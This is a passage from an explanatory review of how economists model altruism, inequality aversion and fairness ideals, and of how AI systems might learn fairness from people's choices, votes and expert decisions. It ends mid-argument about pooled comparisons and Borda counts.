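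Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected much more data from each person. They showed the options as a graph, which let them use many different budgets (50 per person, according to Fehr and Charness). That is enough to estimate *a* and rho separately for each person. About 37 percent of the 148 Berkeley students in this experiment and a later one had a negative rho, meaning they leaned towards equality.

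Fisman and his colleagues also ran a version with two recipients. It measures how much of her own money a chooser would give up and, separately, how she trades off one recipient's payoff against the other's. A person can be stingy and still think that whatever she gives should go to the poorer recipient.

These experiments are weaker at measuring dislike of being behind. On an ordinary budget, giving the recipient more always leaves the chooser with less, so someone who dislikes being behind stops giving when the payoffs are equal, whatever her alpha. If the inequality-averse chooser in the table had a beta of 0.7 instead of 0.6, she would pass 6.7, 5 and 2 tokens, just like the chooser who cares only about the smaller payoff. But she would prefer five each to six for herself and ten for the recipient, while the chooser who cares only about the smaller payoff would accept the six and ten.

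To measure alpha, an experimenter must offer options that let the chooser pay to make a richer person poorer. Andreoni and Miller gave such options to 34 of their students, and eight lowered both payoffs to reduce the gap. Fisman and his colleagues included some budgets on which a student could lower one person's payoff without raising the other's, and no student did. Neither test was large. Fehr and Charness conclude that an experimenter needs many budgets on which one payoff rises as the other falls, and many on which the two rise and fall together.

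### Every game on a five-point grid

In the preprint *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis generated the options at random instead of choosing them by hand. Each game offered two outcomes, each with a payoff for the chooser and one for the other person. All four payoffs ranged from one to five, giving 5⁴ = 625 possible games. In some games, the chooser can give up some of her own payoff to help or hurt the other person. In others, she can change the gap between their payoffs while keeping her own the same. A few games, such as one where both outcomes give each person three, provide no information about her motives.

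Seventy-three undergraduates played online for course credit, in groups of four to eight. They took turns choosing and predicting what another player would choose. Each player gave about 120 responses, with eight seconds for each one.

The researchers also compared 526 formulas, which were the sensible combinations of 17 settings, such as whether to include an altruism term, whether to weight being ahead and being behind separately, and whether to raise payoffs to a power. They fitted each formula to each student's choices and compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a good fit but penalizes every extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than ten points as decisive. In tests on simulated players, the procedure reliably identified the formula that had generated the choices once each player had more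 than 76 games.

The winning formula has seven parameters. For an outcome A, with B as the alternative, it reads:

U(A) = s(x_A − x_B)^g + w(y_A − y_B)^h − α(gap in A, if behind)^k − β(gap in A, if ahead)^k

The weight on the chooser's own payoff is *s*, and *w*, alpha and beta have the same roles as before. The exponents *g*, *h* and *k* let people respond more or less than proportionally to large amounts.

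All the classic formulas did much worse. Andreoni and Miller's came 255th of the 526, a version of Charness and Rabin's came 268th, simple weights on the two payoffs came 273rd, and Fehr and Schmidt's came 292nd. Adding exponents improved the BIC by about 1,300 points on average, compared with about 450 for adding an altruism term. This suggests that much of the classic formulas' shortfall came from modeling people's response to the size of a payoff too rigidly, rather than from leaving out motives.

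On average, students put a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's. About a third put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues treat as a sign that spite is more common than earlier work suggested. They acknowledge that players could expect to meet again, so some may have punished others for strategic reasons. The average weight on the other person's payoff is also close to zero, so estimation errors could have given some mildly generous students negative weights.

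The best-known result, that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, is an average of individual ratios for only 30 students, because the researchers excluded those with a negative weight on either payoff. People whose altruism is close to zero have very large ratios, which can raise the average sharply. For example, two people with ratios of 2 and 16 have an average of nine. On average, the same 30 students gave their own payoff 75.5 percent of the combined weight, or about three times the weight they gave the stranger's.

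The ratio also changes with the amount at stake, because the two payoffs have different exponents. The average exponent was 0.83 on the chooser's own payoff and 1.34 on the other person's, so concern for the other person grew more than proportionally with the amount at stake. A ratio of nine to one for a difference of one point therefore falls to about 4.4 to one for a difference of four points. In this respect, the average student is the opposite of the square-root altruist in the worked example, who cares less and less about each extra dollar for the other person.

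### When the formula leaves out a term

When a formula has no term for altruism or for dislike of inequality, its other terms absorb the effect of the missing motive, as *w* did for the woman who felt greedy keeping the money.

Suppose a modeller fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula to a simple altruist with a *w* of one half. When the altruist is ahead, she acts as if she had a beta of one third, so the modeller concludes that she dislikes being ahead. When she is behind, she still wants the other person to have more. Representing that would take a negative alpha, which the formula rules out, so the best fit is an alpha of zero.

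She then chooses between five dollars each and four dollars for herself with eight for the other person. She values the equal outcome at 7.5 and the unequal one at 8, so she usually takes the unequal one. The fitted model assigns them values of 5 and 4, so it predicts that she will usually take the equal one.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a modeller observes the inequality-averse chooser with a beta of 0.6 only in games where she is ahead. She will choose as if her utility were 0.4x + 0.6y. In the simple altruism formula that is a *w* of 1.5, so she seems to value a stranger's dollar more than her own. The model then predicts that she will accept six dollars for herself and ten for the other person, but she refuses that offer. More choices from games where she is ahead would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong estimate.

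Stanley and colleagues estimate how much each simplification worsens the BIC of their winning formula:

| Simplification | Increase in BIC | What the model can no longer tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the altruism term | about 442 | Concern for others and concern about gaps |
| Use one weight for all gaps | about 233 | Dislike of being behind and of being ahead |
| Use one exponent for all terms | about 193 | Which payoffs people respond to disproportionately |
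| Fix the weight on one's own payoff | about 135 | Ordinary self-interest and self-sacrifice |

A model without an altruism term has particular trouble with hostile choices. It may not distinguish someone who enjoys lowering other people's payoffs from someone who enjoys being ahead of them, though the first would still harm a person who was already far behind.

But adding every plausible term makes each one harder to measure. The researchers simulated players with known parameters and then estimated those parameters. The average correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.97 for a formula with one parameter, 0.63 for the winning formula and 0.44 for a formula with nine parameters. The winning formula recovered altruism well (0.86) but dislike of being ahead only moderately (0.60).

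### Is it worse to be ahead or behind?

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and most later research supported this. Stanley and colleagues found the opposite in a study of students. The average beta, which measures dislike of being ahead, was 0.26, while the average alpha, which measures dislike of being behind, was only 0.02. About 68 percent of the students had a higher beta than alpha. But when they predicted other people's choices, they expected others to mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

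The reversal is less surprising in light of a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), which Fehr and Charness summarize. It combined 297 estimates from 41 articles:

| Type of experiment | Dislike of being behind (α) | Dislike of being ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Strategic games | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Dictator games | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The classic ordering, in which people mind being behind more than being ahead, comes from strategic games such as the ultimatum game, where players may see each other as opponents. In dictator games, which Fehr and Charness consider the cleanest evidence about preferences, people minded being ahead more. A high alpha (the estimated dislike of being behind) from an ultimatum game may partly reflect anger at the person who made a low offer.

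Comparing alpha and beta is still a problem when the formula also has an altruism term. Giving the two kinds of gap separate weights is not enough to identify all the weights if the exponents are all 1, although Stanley and colleagues argue that it is. The modeller can move any amount from the weight on the chooser's own payoff to the weight on the other person's, add the same amount to alpha and subtract it from beta, without changing any outcome's utility. The table shows an example that starts with the average weights from the experiment and moves 0.13.

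| | Own payoff | Other's payoff | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from the experiment | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Equivalent weights if all exponents are 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Both rows give a utility of 2.72 when the chooser has five dollars and the other person has two, and 1.55 when the payoffs are reversed. But the upper row describes someone who is barely altruistic and dislikes being ahead, while the lower row describes a moderate altruist with the classic ordering. All 625 games together couldn't distinguish these two descriptions.

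The exponents distinguish the two descriptions, so the reversal depends on how well the experiment measured them. In the simulations, the exponents on one's own payoff and on the gaps were the hardest parameters to recover, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.37. To stabilise the fitting, a small penalty also pulled the own-payoff weight towards one and the altruism weight towards zero. When two descriptions fit almost equally well, the penalty favours the one with less altruism.

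They checked whether the reversal was an artefact. They simulated players with the fitted parameters, refitted the formula and found almost no bias in the average beta, which is reassuring if people have the curvature that the formula gives them. They also compared two simpler agents without exponents, an envious one with an alpha of 0.75 and a beta of 0.25, and one that disliked being ahead, with these numbers swapped. The agent that disliked being ahead fitted the students better when its own-payoff weight was high and its altruism low, and the envious agent fitted better in the opposite case. But the algebra predicts this pattern whichever description is right, because an agent that dislikes being ahead, with weights of 0.7 on itself and 0.05 on the other person, makes exactly the same choices as an envious agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.55.

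The choices are more informative about the total weight a person puts on someone poorer and on someone richer, because these totals are the same in both rows of the table. Still ignoring the exponents, the totals are about 0.42 for a poorer person and 0.04 for a richer one, as shares of the combined weight on the two payoffs. The dictator games in the meta-analysis give 0.39 and −0.27. The two sets of estimates are close for a poorer person but differ for a richer one. The average student in the grid experiment was roughly indifferent to a richer person's payoff, whereas the average participant in the earlier dictator games would have paid something to reduce it.

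A modeller needs only these totals to predict choices between two known payoffs. The split between altruism and dislike of inequality matters when the chooser can't compare payoffs, for example when she decides whether to help a stranger whose income she doesn't know. If only the altruism term still applies, the table's upper row implies that she values a dollar for the stranger at about seven cents of her own money, and the lower row implies about 33 cents.

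## What do people call fair, and can a model learn it from their judgements and votes?

The formulas for altruism and inequality aversion use only the final payoffs, so they leave out how a gap between two people arose. Most people want to know whether the richer person won a lottery or did better work, and they often disagree about what would justify the gap.

### Rival ideas of a fair share

In most dictator games neither player has earned the money, so nearly every view of fairness recommends an even split. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues tried to separate these views by having players produce the money first. They gave each of 96 first-year business students in Norway 300 kroner, about 50 dollars, to invest across two games. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled, so her income depended partly on choice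 and partly on luck. She then saw what she and another student had invested and produced in a game, and proposed how to divide the total.

The researchers considered three ideals. A strict egalitarian splits the total equally. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible only for their choices, so she divides the total in proportion to what each person invested, regardless of the rates of return. A libertarian lets each person keep what they produced. The table shows how much Anna should get under each ideal when she plays with Ben.

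| Anna invests | Ben invests | Total | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 100, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 200, doubled | 100, quadrupled | 800 | 400 | 533 | 400 |

The difficulty is that Anna also wants money for herself. In slightly simplified notation, Cappelen and colleagues gave each student this utility function:

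U = sy − f(y − m)²/(2X)

Here *y* is what she keeps, *m* is what she considers her fair share and *X* is the total. The weights *s* and *f* measure how much she cares about money and about fairness. Her best choice is to keep *m* + (*s*/*f*)*X*, which is her fair share plus a selfish bonus.

Suppose Anna keeps 800 in the game in the table's top row. She could be a libertarian who takes exactly her fair share, or a strict egalitarian with an *s*/*f* of 0.3, who thinks 500 is fair and takes 300 more. Her choice in Ben's position would show which she is, because a libertarian would keep only 200 there and the egalitarian would again keep 800.

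Under all three ideals, the average offer is half of the total, because whatever one player loses under an ideal, the other gains. Average offers therefore couldn't distinguish the ideals, so the researchers needed each student to make choices in different situations.

The students offered 27 percent on average, slightly more than people usually give in standard dictator games. The researchers estimated that 43.5 percent of them were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. More than half therefore cared about what the other person had invested, which Cappelen and colleagues take as evidence that fairness is more than a dislike of unequal incomes.

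The exact share of students holding each ideal is less certain. Three quarters of the students offered less than any of the ideals required, so the researchers could estimate how common each ideal was but couldn't classify individuals. Most students also invested all 300 kroner, 200 in one game and 100 in the other, so those who invested more in one game had usually invested less in the other. That gave them only a weak claim to a larger share, which may have made equal division more attractive than it would be after real work.

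### What impartial spectators choose

In an experiment Konow published in 2000, students in Los Angeles divided earnings between two other people who had done a task. The students were impartial spectators, meaning that they gained nothing from the division. They mostly divided the money in proportion to how much each person had produced.

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used the method with the general public, recruiting about 1,000 spectators in the United States and about 1,000 in Norway. They also recruited workers online, paired them, and provisionally gave one worker in each pair six dollars and the other nothing. Each spectator decided whether to move any of the money between the workers in one real pair.

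The researchers randomly assigned spectators to one of three versions. In the luck version, a lottery had determined who got the six dollars. In the merit version, the money had gone to the more productive worker. The efficiency version also used a lottery, but the lucky worker lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker received.

The spectator's utility function has no term for her own money:

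U = −(f/2)(y − m)² − cy

Now *y* is the share she gives to the worker who started with nothing, *m* is the share she considers fair for that worker, and *c* is the cost of moving money. Her best choice is *m* − *c*/*f*. When moving money is free, she chooses *m*, so the modeller can read her view of fairness directly from her choice. With a player who has a stake, the modeller first has to estimate the selfish bonus.

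Americans and Norwegians differed a good deal, but both groups responded strongly to merit.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Divided equally, all versions together | 42.3% | 63.3% |
| Moved nothing, all versions together | 32.4% | 14.8% |
| Estimated share of meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Divided equally after luck (approximate) | 55% | 77% |
| Divided equally after merit (approximate) | 17% | 35% |

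Meritocrats accept gaps that come from productivity but not gaps that come from luck. Almås and colleagues estimated the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share of spectators who favoured the lucky worker from the share who favoured the productive one. Fewer than 1 percent of spectators gave more to the worker who had started with nothing, so the estimate roughly equals the drop in the share who divided the money equally when merit replaced luck. The approximate figures in the table are based on this relationship and assume that the three versions had equally many spectators and that the cost of moving money didn't change how many divided equally. The second assumption fits the finding that the cost had a negligible effect on the inequality that spectators chose.

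These results are hard to explain by concern for the workers' welfare alone. As the researchers point out, a utilitarian who thinks an extra dollar does more good for a poorer person would divide the money equally whether luck or merit had determined the earnings, and would hesitate only when moving money wasted some of it. The spectators seemed to respond more to whether the inequality came from luck or merit than to how much money was wasted.

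People who reward merit don't always give the winner everything. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, measure inequality from 0 for equal division to 100 for one worker getting everything. They report that average inequality rose by about 20 points in the United States and 15 in Norway when merit rather than luck determined the winner. It would have risen by roughly twice as much or more if everyone who stopped dividing equally had left the other worker with nothing. However, many Americans accepted extreme inequality in the experiments described in NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026), where more than 7,000 participants saw how a winner and a runner-up had performed and decided how much money to move between them.

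The spectator design also has drawbacks. Cappelen and colleagues had given their own players a stake because a person with nothing to lose doesn't have to show that she will act on her principles, and her answers may depend heavily on how the experimenter words the question. Real payments to workers make a spectator's choice more serious, but she still gives up no money herself.

The American and Norwegian experiment also can't identify individual meritocrats, because each spectator made only one decision. It defines libertarians as spectators who gave everything to the lottery winner. Some may believe people own what they win, but others may have been reluctant to interfere.

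### Disagreement about luck

The same research group later ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the source of inequality again mattered much more to participants than the cost of redistribution. Countries differed mainly in whether people considered inequality caused by luck fair.

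The meritocratic view was most common in the Western world. According to AlphaGalileo, most people in China and India opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* puts Norway and China at opposite ends of the range.

Almås and colleagues describe early results in which people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality than people inside it when the inequality came from a lottery, but less when it came from performance. A model trained on Western spectators would therefore tend to overstate how much the source of inequality matters to people elsewhere.

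### Compromises between people who want different things

Spectators can also help researchers study what an AI system should do when its users disagree. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked Americans recruited online to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests. Each participant made 20 such choices after seeing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example the numbers were:

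| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guest's enjoyment | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| The other guest's enjoyment | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

A manager who wants the most equal outcome serves drink 1. One who cares about the person who enjoys the drink least serves drink 2, one who cares about total enjoyment serves drink 3, and one who wants somebody to be as happy as possible serves drink 4.

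The researchers scored every drink on these four goals and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight each participant gave to each goal. Their model was a softmax choice rule with four weights that add up to one. In the basic version, concern for the less happy guest best described 83 percent of the 36 participants. The results were broadly similar when a robot was the manager and when the guests were friends or strangers.

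To test the model, they estimated the weights of half the participants from half the choices, averaged them, and used the averages to predict what the other participants would do in the remaining choices. The predictions were right 73 percent of the time in the basic version, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

That is good evidence of a shared pattern, but somewhat weaker evidence about the motive. Drinks that do well for the less happy guest also tend to give both guests similar enjoyment, so the two goals often lead to the same choice. The researchers chose some options to separate the goals and fitted all four weights together, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

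When participants could serve the same guests two or three drinks, many tried to help whichever guest would be less happy over the whole series, even if that meant a less balanced choice in one round. A model that scored each round separately could mistake a fair sequence for a series of partly unfair choices.

### Hiding people's own position

In another version of the drinks task, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which one. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this kind of thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, as a way to choose principles for a society. People behind the veil have a stake in the outcome, but they can't favour themselves because they don't know which position is theirs.

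Concern for the less happy guest now best described only 48 percent of participants, and total happiness mattered more than before. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to everyone's choices, the less happy guest's happiness had a weight of 0.52 and total happiness had 0.48. Some participants seemed to treat the choice as a gamble, including one who explained that "one of us might as well be very happy".

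Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Across five studies, 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow in a group harvesting task where some positions were better than others. The assistant could prioritize the worst-off player or try to maximize the group's total harvest. People who didn't know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off player more often than people who did.

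The two results are compatible because the studies used different comparison groups. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew their position and could favour themselves. Gates and colleagues compared people behind the veil with spectators, who had no position. The veil may make people with a stake more concerned about the worst-off than they would be if they knew their position, but still less concerned than spectators. Payment may also matter, since the harvesting studies had real stakes and the drinks were imaginary.

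Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain people's choices, and that people behind the veil were more likely to bring up fairness unprompted. Those people were also more likely to keep their principle after learning their position, when some had a selfish reason to switch. This stability is useful for training a model because designers would like its principles to remain acceptable to people who later learn how those principles affect them.

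### Learning from people with a stake

Voters and interested parties usually know how a decision will affect them. A model trained on their choices therefore learns which rules they would accept, which depends on both their interests and their views of fairness.

*WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), describes a model for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organizations that distribute it. The researchers worked with the charity's staff, food donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organizations. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a donation. The descriptions of recipients included travel time, local poverty and income, access to food, the organization's size and when it had last received a donation.

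The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's comparisons. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whichever version represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients and gives more points to those near the top. The system adds the points and recommends the highest scorers to the charity's dispatcher. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave the staff the most influence and the donors the least.

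When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it sent more food to needier areas than the staff had, without making the drives noticeably longer. Participants also felt that the models represented their beliefs. These results are encouraging, but few people built models, and the comparison with the staff's decisions was a simulation.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system directly to win votes. Four players received coins in each round, and one player often got more than the others. They could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent and was then paid out according to a redistribution rule. After playing under two rules, they voted for one and played again under the winning rule.

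The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used these simulated players to train another network to design a redistribution rule that would win as many votes as possible. When real people voted, the resulting rule beat equal division, a libertarian rule and a liberal egalitarian rule.

The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules differ in how they treat a player's starting wealth. Suppose a fund has two contributors. Rosa has ten coins and puts in five, while Sam has two and puts in both. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. The libertarian rule divides it in proportion to the number of coins each player contributed, so Rosa gets 8 and Sam gets 3.2. The liberal egalitarian rule divides it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed, so Sam gets about 7.5 and Rosa about 3.7.

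The trained rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it was tougher on people who contributed little. Players got almost nothing back unless they put in about half of their coins.

A rule can win a vote without being fair. When one player starts rich and three start poor, a rule that favours the poorer players can win three of the four votes, whether or not a spectator would call it fair. Koster and colleagues recognized that training on votes could let a majority mistreat a minority. The poorer players may have sincerely thought the rule fair, but we can't tell from their votes alone.

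In a follow-up, Koster and colleagues (2025) trained a system to maximize players' total gains instead of votes. The system divided a shared pool of resources among the players, who could give some back to keep the pool going. It gave generously when resources allowed and temporarily gave less to players who didn't give back. The players' gains were also roughly equal. After studying the system's behavior, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that performed about as well and was more popular with players.

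### Learning from experts' decisions

A university admissions board may have years of past decisions but no written formula for fairness. In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Blandin and Kash (2024) give this as an example of where a system could learn fairness from those decisions. Their method assumes that an expert maximizes a weighted sum of accuracy and several measures of fairness between groups, and looks for the weights that best explain the expert's decisions.

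One such measure, demographic parity, requires a system to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the *qualified* people in each group. If 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another are qualified, a perfectly accurate system satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity.

The method starts with an arbitrary classifier and measures how its accuracy and fairness differ from the expert's. It then finds weights for accuracy and fairness that emphasize those differences, trains a new classifier to maximize the weighted sum, and repeats until the new classifier is nearly indistinguishable from the expert.

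The experts in the experiments were four fairness algorithms, not people, so Blandin and Kash could compare the inferred weights with known goals. When an algorithm aimed for demographic parity or equal opportunity, the method usually gave that measure a large weight. The weights also transferred fairly well. Blandin and Kash learned them from predictions about incomes in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi. These classifiers usually matched the experts' fairness more closely than classifiers trained to copy individual predictions.

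An admissions board would be a harder test because its members may disagree, change their standards or have prejudices that the method would learn along with their principles. Blandin and Kash also acknowledge that identifiability is a problem for their method.

### What the inputs have to record

A model can learn to reward merit only if its data show how people got their money. Suppose a modeller trains a model on American spectators' choices about how to divide money between two workers. Luck decided who got the money in half the cases and merit in the other half, but the modeller records only that one worker got six dollars and the other got nothing. About 55 percent of spectators divide the money equally after luck and 17 percent after merit, so the model predicts that 36 percent will do so in both cases. If the modeller also records whether luck or merit decided the payment, even a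 simple model can learn the difference.

The vote-trained rule could take starting wealth into account because its inputs included each player's starting coins as well as her contribution. Without the starting coins, it couldn't have distinguished giving two coins out of two from giving two out of ten. The drinks model can't learn about need or merit because Gates and colleagues deliberately left both out of the task. It would recommend the same drink even if one guest had carried the other's luggage all day.

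Even when a model includes need as an input, the measure may be rough. The food-donation model uses an area's poverty rate and incomes, which can miss poor families in a rich neighbourhood.

Outside the laboratory, the modeller also needs to know what people believed when they judged. Two meritocrats with the same view of fairness will disagree about whether a rich man's income is fair if one thinks he worked for it and the other thinks he was lucky. Almås and colleagues report evidence that people's beliefs about the roles of work and luck tend to suit their own interests. A model that doesn't include those beliefs may treat a disagreement about the facts as a disagreement about fairness.

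Giving a model information that the decision-maker didn't have causes a different error. Blandin and Kash's data included each person's true outcome, which the experts had to predict. Without a correction, the model's fairness weights would have been adjusted to explain the experts' mistaken predictions as deliberate choices. Blandin and Kash therefore required the learned classifier to make the same decision about two people who differed only in their true outcome. An admissions model would need a similar restriction, since a board that rejected a student who later excelled didn't know how well she would do.

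## How much do people differ, and what does one model for everyone learn?

Two people can agree about who earned what and still divide the money differently, because one cares more about others or dislikes unequal payoffs that the other accepts. A modeller can fit one set of weights to everyone, a separate set to each person, or one set to each of a few types of people. Economists who have compared these approaches report that models with a few types predict choices about as well as a separate model for each person.

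### The types that researchers find

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave 174 Zurich students 117 choices between two ways to divide money with another player, and repeated the choices three months later. In a third of the choices, the student simply picked a division. In the rest, the other player had first treated the student kindly or unkindly. The researchers dropped 14 students whose choices were too erratic to model.

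The researchers used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a fixed number of types, each with its own weights and noise level. Fitting the model estimates each type's weights and share of the population together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each student belongs to each type. The researchers chose the number of types but didn't specify what any of them should be like.

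Dividing the students into three types gave the cleanest sorting. The table shows how much each type would pay to raise the other player's payoff by one dollar, next to the estimate from a single model for all the students.

| | Share of students | Pays when ahead | Pays when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
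| Averse to being behind | about 10% | about nothing | 78 cents to *lower* it by a dollar |
| One model for everyone | | 33 cents | about 10 cents |

The single model describes a person who always wants others to have more. But in some situations, up to 20 percent of the students paid to reduce the other player's payoff, and the model has to treat those choices as noise.

The types were fairly stable. After three months, 76 percent of students were still the same type. The small group averse to being behind was the least stable. Only 56.5 percent of its members in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

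Students may not resemble other people, though. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) analysed four datasets from 2017 and 2020. The 1,731 participants were broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland, and could pay various prices to raise or lower another person's payoff.

Their method doesn't assume any utility function. It groups people whose raw choices are similar, and the researcher decides how far a person may be from the centre of her group before the algorithm starts a new one. The same three groups appeared in all four datasets:

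- Inequality-averse people, 45 to 53 percent, paid to help those who had less and to reduce the payoffs of those who had more.
- Altruistic people, 30 to 42 percent, paid to help those who had less but didn't pay to reduce anyone's payoff.
- Mainly selfish people, 10 to 24 percent, mostly took as much money as they could.

When the researchers allowed only two groups, the algorithm merged selfish people with inequality-averse people in one dataset and with altruists in another. When they allowed four or five, the extra groups contained less than 2 percent of people in three of the four datasets.

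Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, used the same method to compare 815 Swiss adults with 65 Zurich students. About half of the adults were inequality-averse, but the students had no such group. About 55 percent of the students were mainly selfish and the rest were altruistic. The student sample was small, but only one student mostly equalized payoffs, when the researchers would have expected 20 to 30 to do so if the students had been like the adults. They estimated that older people disliked inequality more, that among young people those with more education cared less about others, and that income made no apparent difference.

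One group of Zurich students contained no selfish type, while another was mostly selfish. The price of giving probably explains part of this difference, since people who help only when it is cheap look selfish if every gift is expensive. Bruhin and colleagues included many choices in which helping cost very little. They suspect that earlier studies, several of which classed about half of their participants as selfish, mistook moderate altruists for selfish people.

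### How well types predict

Bruhin and colleagues tested their three types on a trust game, in which one player can hand control of some money to another, who decides whether to repay the trust. Age, gender, personality and other personal characteristics explained 5.9 percent of the variation in who repaid it. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9 percent, and adding each student's own estimated weights raised it only to 37.4 percent. The three-type model has 12 preference parameters, while separate models of the 160 students have 640 in total.

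The types also led to a clearly wrong prediction. Students averse to being behind repaid trust about as often as the moderate altruists did, but the model implied that they never would, because it estimated that they put no positive weight on anyone else's payoff.

In the Swiss population data, Fehr and colleagues compared four ways of predicting choices that the models had not been fitted to. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's choice exactly. The three-type model was right 66.5 to 72.5 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and separate models for each person were right 67.9 to 70.4 percent. The three-type model also predicted choices better than a single model for everyone in all four datasets.

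The fourth method, gradient-boosted trees, is a machine-learning algorithm that combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It correctly predicted at least 96.8 percent of the choices it was trained on, but only 27.9 to 33.0 percent of new ones. This is good evidence that a utility function helps when the payoffs change. It's weaker evidence against flexible models in general, because decision trees extrapolate poorly to payoffs unlike those they were trained on.

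### Clusters or a continuum

A model with three types can predict well even if people's preferences vary continuously, because most people may be close enough to one of the types. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis instead gave each student in the five-point-grid experiment her own continuous weights.

Bruhin and colleagues could place almost every student in one type with near certainty, but this doesn't show that the types are separate clusters. With this many choices, even a student near the boundary between two types can get a very confident label. Suppose each of her choices is on average 5 percent more likely under the slightly closer type. After 117 choices, the odds in favour of that type are 1.05¹¹⁷, or about 300 to 1. The students' individual weights also varied considerably within each type.

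Better evidence comes from the raw choices that Epper and colleagues plotted before running their algorithm. Most of the adults fell into one of three clumps: people who usually equalized payoffs, people who usually helped those with less but otherwise chose what paid themselves most, and people who usually chose what paid themselves most regardless.

People's choices can fall into distinct groups even when their preferences vary smoothly. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with ten dollars splits it evenly if her beta, which measures how much she dislikes being ahead, is above one half, and keeps it all if her beta is below that. A population with betas spread smoothly from zero to one would therefore produce one group that keeps everything and another that splits evenly. It's still unclear whether the motives behind people's choices in these games are as distinct as the choices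 themselves.

### One model for a divided population

Suppose people choose between keeping ten dollars and splitting it evenly with a stranger. Sixty percent always keep it and 40 percent always split it. If a modeller fits one Bradley-Terry model to all their choices, the best-fitting utility gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of keeping the money.

The model describes a mildly selfish person who keeps the money 60 percent of the time and splits it otherwise, but nobody in the population behaves that way. The 40 percent of people who split the money make the model's predictions less certain, but a system that maximizes the fitted score will still never split it, because keeping it always has the higher score.

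For this pair of options, collecting more anonymous choices wouldn't reveal the problem, because a divided population produces the same proportion of each choice as identical people who each keep the money 60 percent of the time. Two choices from each person would be enough to tell the populations apart. In the divided population, everyone would make the same choice twice, while the identical people would do so only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

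Pooling can also produce a motive that nobody has. Suppose the same people also choose between ten dollars for themselves with nothing for the stranger, and nine dollars each. Sharing now costs them one dollar instead of five, but the selfish 60 percent still take the ten dollars and the others still share. If the modeller fits the simple altruism formula, *x* + *wy*, to both sets of choices, the only values that fit are a *w* of −1 and a temperature of about 25. These values describe one very erratic person who would pay a dollar to take a dollar from a stranger, although the population contains only egoists and equal sharers.

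### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that fitting one score to everyone's comparisons of more than two options amounts to holding a vote by Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. If the two numbers differed, raising or lowering the option's score would improve the fit. When each pair of options comes up equally often, options with higher scores have more predicted wins, and so more actual wins. The scores then rank the options by how often they win, as the Borda count does.

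A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding an option can change the order of the others. Suppose the modeller adds a third option to the ten-dollar example, in which a person keeps four dollars and gives away six. The selfish people like it least, and the equal sharers rank it between the other two.

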